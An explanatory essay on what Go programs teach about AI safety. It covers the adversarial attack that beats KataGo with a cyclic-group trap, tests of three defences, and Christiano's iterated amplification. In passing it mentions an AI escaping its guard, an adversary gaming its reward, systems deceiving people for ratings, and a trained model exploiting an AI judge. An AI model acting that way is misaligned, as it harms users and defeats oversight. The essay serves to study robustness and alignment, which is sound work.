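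Yudkowsky's third idea, cognitive uncontainability, is that people can't anticipate a system's solution because it considers options they would never look at. In the strong form, they can't understand why the solution works even after seeing it. An 11th-century engineer who saw a diagram of an air conditioner wouldn't know the physics needed to recognise it as a way to cool a house. People fully understand Go's simple rules, so Yudkowsky expected much stranger solutions in areas they understand poorly. His example was the brain of a person guarding an AI that is trying to escape.

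He also pointed out that someone facing a smarter opponent may not notice anything wrong until the end. He didn't think AlphaGo had hidden its strength on purpose, since it probably had no model of human players and chose its moves as if it were playing another AlphaGo.

### The loss of game four

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by calling it "superhuman with bugs". He now thought most of its moves that looked stupid were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He called the period in which people can still exploit such flaws the "Kasparov Window".

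The loss also weakened his explanation of the earlier games. He wrote that they might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, rather than because the program's play was beyond human understanding. But he thought chess programs had left the window years before, so everything he had said about efficiency still held for them.

He added that MIRI had not studied flawed superhuman systems in much detail. Their flaws depend on how engineers build them, and he expected such systems to matter only if AI did little to improve itself. He hoped that developers of a real AGI would avoid building systems that were both superhuman and flawed.

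One loss is weak evidence of a particular flaw, and Yudkowsky himself said that nobody knew yet whether the problem was fundamental or superficial. A plan that repeatedly beats a much stronger program would be better evidence.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for which they trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They call this program the adversary and KataGo the victim.

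The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes KataGo would make. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights directly.

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the computer Go rules KataGo used. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

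They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It works as follows:

1. The attacker places a group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The attacker fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures all of it at once, which usually decides the game.

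KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing some of the stones around it. But for most of the game its network estimates a chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often collapses just one move before KataGo loses the ring.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
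| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any person in normal play, and 10 million would take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

More search helps less than one might expect because the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in those positions, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. In a sample of games where KataGo ran 1,600 simulations, its last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. An adversary trained against deeper search set its traps earlier, and the average was 8.4 moves in games it won against KataGo running 10 million simulations. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations to find the saving move in each of five lost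 positions, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary plays Go at the level of a novice. It ranked at about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't describe these results, because a 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would make the adversary by far the strongest player in the world.

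### Other programs and a human attacker

The weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues separately trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. It won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

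Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, showed that a person could also defeat Go programs, which Lee Sedol had called an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the adversary's games, learned its plan and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, which ran a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's website, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations per move. Other players have used the plan against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

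The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from this that programs hadn't passed people after all. Its author had assumed that the adversary must be a brilliant Go player, and was surprised that novices could beat it and that people could copy its plan. Whether the title is right depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo is far better than any person in normal games, which is the sense in which Grace dated superhuman Go to 2017, but some people can still beat it. Strength in normal games is usually the more useful measure for a system that plays games, but whether anyone can beat it matters more if the system has to withstand an opponent looking for weaknesses.

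### Three attempts at a defence

People can easily learn to recognise the trap, so it seems a superhuman program should be able to as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Gleave, Pelrine and Wang, who had worked on the original attack, supervised the project.

The first defence was to train on examples of the attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the trap was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against an improved KataGo, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues attacked newer versions and found that a modified plan with a larger ring still worked in May 2024.

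They also found an unrelated weakness in the version from December 2023. KataGo would give away two stones as if it could capture one in return. But that capture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker used the delay to rescue a group that had been lost. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input that marked such captures as illegal. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, and fewer when it ran more.

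For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it trained against, though it rarely reached a 100% win rate against opponents that played the rest of the game badly. The last attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computation used for the defended program.

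The third defence changed the type of network. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that breaks down for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets information pass directly between any two parts of the board. They estimated that it reached the level of the top human players with enough search, but it still had the same weakness.

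| Defence | Result against the original adversary | Best new attack at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Never lost | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat it reliably | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games at 512 simulations | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but not impractical. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. The undefended KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096 simulations.

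The result for the vision transformer suggests that the cause of the weakness is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely candidate. Both players have the same blind spot, so neither attacks rings or learns to defend them. If so, it might help to train against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, or to use DeepNash's method. They also suggest training against many more attacks, but they would need a way to find attacks with less computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

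Researchers have continued to work on methods that need less compute to find a system's failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches, without first training an adversary, for situations that cause a system to fail. Its discussion of adversarial attacks still cites the original result against KataGo and mentions no Go program that has since withstood a newly trained attacker.

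### Which of Yudkowsky's claims survive

Go programs are not instrumentally efficient. Yudkowsky's definition rules out any flaw that people know about and can predict, and KataGo's misjudgment of surrounded rings is such a flaw. A player who sees KataGo ignore a surrounded ring should not conclude that the ring is safe. Yudkowsky's advice is still good for normal positions, where a person who disagrees with KataGo is nearly always wrong. But it needs an exception for positions unlike those the program trained on, and people may not be able to recognise all of these.

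His claim about chess may still be right, since neither team attacked a chess program, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But there is now less reason to believe it. In 2021, an observer could have said the same about Go, because programs beat everyone and nobody knew how to exploit them. Researchers would have to attack chess programs just as hard to know that they are free of such flaws.

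Unforeseen maxima apply better to a general system, because they depend on the goal and not on how well the program plays. The adversaries are a clearer example than AlphaGo's narrow wins. The first one was rewarded for winning, and it won by getting its opponent to pass, which fully satisfied the reward although nobody would call it good Go.

Cognitive uncontainability still describes KataGo's normal play, since people can't predict most of its moves or see the point of all of them. But Pelrine could beat it without predicting its next move, because he only had to know that it would fail to defend the ring, whatever else it did. More general systems may also be impossible to follow in detail and still fail in a way that an opponent can count on.

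Yudkowsky's revised note has proved the most accurate. He suspected that people might be able to exploit a superhuman program for a long period, and that period has lasted at least from 2017 to 2024.

It isn't obvious whether flaws like KataGo's would make an AGI safer. People might find a flawed AGI easier to stop, but they would have to find the flaw first, and the AGI probably wouldn't let them practice against it millions of times. Flaws also make a system less trustworthy as a tool. If developers use one AI system to judge another during training, the system being trained could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the adversary exploited KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder outside Go. Attackers can only use legal moves against a Go program, and its average play is far above human level, which isn't true of most AI systems.

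### Christiano's analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), published a day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, is about the program's training loop rather than its style of play. He called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

The strategy is his answer to the problem of choosing a reward. Developers can program a reward for winning at Go, but not for giving good advice on economic policy. They could reward something measurable instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a capable system might learn to get high ratings by deceiving or manipulating people.

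Christiano noticed that AlphaGo Zero's network learns its moves by imitating the search, not directly from the reward. If developers found another way to improve a system's choices while keeping its goals intact, they could replace the search with it and run the same loop. He called this iterated amplification.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first guess (the prior) | The network's move probabilities | The model's direct answer to a question |
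| Slow improvement (amplification) | A tree search that uses the network 1,600 times per move | A person who splits the question up and gives the parts to copies of the model |
| Imitation (distillation) | Training the network to predict the search's choice | Training the model to give the combined answer directly |
| Outside check | The winner under the rules of Go | None |

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Measuring the long-term results would take about ten years per design. Instead, a person could ask copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The copies' answers would come from training on smaller questions, such as how much maintenance costs or which groups of passengers a route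 serves badly. The person then combines the answers and decides, for example, how much disruption during construction is acceptable. The model is supposed to learn people's values from how they combine the answers, while also learning about transport.

At first the model is untrained, so the person does all the work and can answer only easy questions well. Once the model has learned to answer these, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Each round only has to produce answers a little better than those the model would give alone.

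### Three objections to the analogy

Christiano himself raised the first objection, that a tree search pursuing a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned. Any simple goal leaves out things people care about, and a better search finds better ways to exploit the gap. He hoped that letting a well-meaning system think for longer would make it both smarter and better aligned. AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence for this, because its search has a simple goal that happens to be the right one. The program shows only that repeated improvement and imitation can produce great skill.

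A commenter on the post raised the second objection, that the imitation step may be unsafe. A network trained to copy good answers could match them in training but behave differently elsewhere. The commenter considered this the hardest part of the approach. Another commenter suggested remedies, including adversarial training and methods for verifying a network's behaviour or understanding how it works.

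KataGo has since strengthened this objection. Its network learns by imitating its own search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and is excellent on average but badly wrong about rings of stones. This self-training didn't correct the error because the search relied on the same mistaken network. Adversarial training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In Go, such an error loses a game, but a general assistant with a similar gap might act on the wrong goal in a situation its training had missed.

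The commenter also doubted that a safe version of the method could compete with an unrestricted one. They roughly estimated a 5% chance that building an AGI with the safe version would take at most twice as long, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he had given his basic strategy perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually training harmless versions of leading reinforcement learning systems. Neither estimate rests on much data, but the disagreement matters because developers in a race may not use a method that slows them down a lot.

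The third objection is that a game of Go has a real winner. Even if both players move at random, somebody wins, and the result helps correct the network's forecasts. Nothing comparable happens when a person combines answers about transport policy. One participant in the discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect and more likely to be stable.

Errors could build up as the questions get harder. Suppose that each harder question requires two correct answers to easier ones, that errors are independent, and that the model copies the combined answers perfectly. If it gets 99% of the easiest questions right, it will get 98% right at the next level, then 96%, 92% and 85%. After ten steps it would almost always be wrong. A person who notices inconsistent answers could slow this down, but only where the mistakes are visible.

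### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without an outside reward. They used five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network.

The simplest problem uses a list of 64 items in which each item points to another. The model has to say where it ends up after following the pointers a given number of times, up to 63. To find the item 13 steps from a starting point, it can break the question up:

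1. Which item is six steps from the start?
2. Which item is six steps from that one?
3. Which item does that one point to?

The model answers the first two questions, and the answer to the third is in the list. Once the model can answer six-step questions, it can produce correct training examples for 13-step questions, which it then learns to answer directly.

In all five problems, the model trained with amplification learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question and combine the answers. A second network learned from these and produced the rest.

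This partly answers the third objection. The loop was stable without a reward for the final answer, but the lowest-level questions, such as which item another one points to, always received correct answers, so the model had some ground truth to learn from. Questions about policy may never reduce to facts that anyone can look up.

The experiments also used a short program written by the researchers, rather than a person, to split up the questions. Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about whether people can do the same for real problems. The experiments didn't test the first two objections either, because the tasks involved no conflict between what people want and what a system might pursue, and nobody searched for unusual inputs on which the trained model would fail.

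OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its "very early stages" and announced plans to use real human feedback. The nonprofit Ought studied whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them up and delegating the parts. Christiano later stressed that he was aiming for an AI that tries to do what people want, and that such an AI could still make catastrophic mistakes.

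Similar training loops later succeeded in AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but both kept the outside check that iterated amplification was supposed to do without. So their success doesn't show whether the loop can be trusted on questions nobody can check.

### Using present systems as tests

Professionals and amateurs practised against KataGo and used it to analyse their games for years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. Wang and colleagues needed a program trained to look for failures, and once it had found one, an amateur could understand the failure from the game records. Years of good behaviour in normal use are therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious flaw. This lesson applies even if a more general system is unlike KataGo and has different flaws, because it is about how people look for them.

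Lessons about particular mechanisms are less likely to carry over. If self-play caused the blind spot, a language model trained mostly on human text might not have a similar one, though it could have others. The 2018 experiments, by contrast, used a loop that could run on almost any kind of model, but their tasks were so simple that they left out human judgement, the difficult part of the proposal.

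Christiano suggested that researchers could test candidate alignment methods by building them into AlphaGo Zero's design. One such experiment would train a Go program without telling it who won. People would split the judgement of a position into smaller questions, such as whether a group is safe or who controls a corner, and the program would learn only from how they combined the answers. The researchers would then use the real results of the games to measure how far the program's judgement was from the truth. They could also train an adversary against it to see whether the imitation step had left a weakness that neither the people nor the program had noticed.
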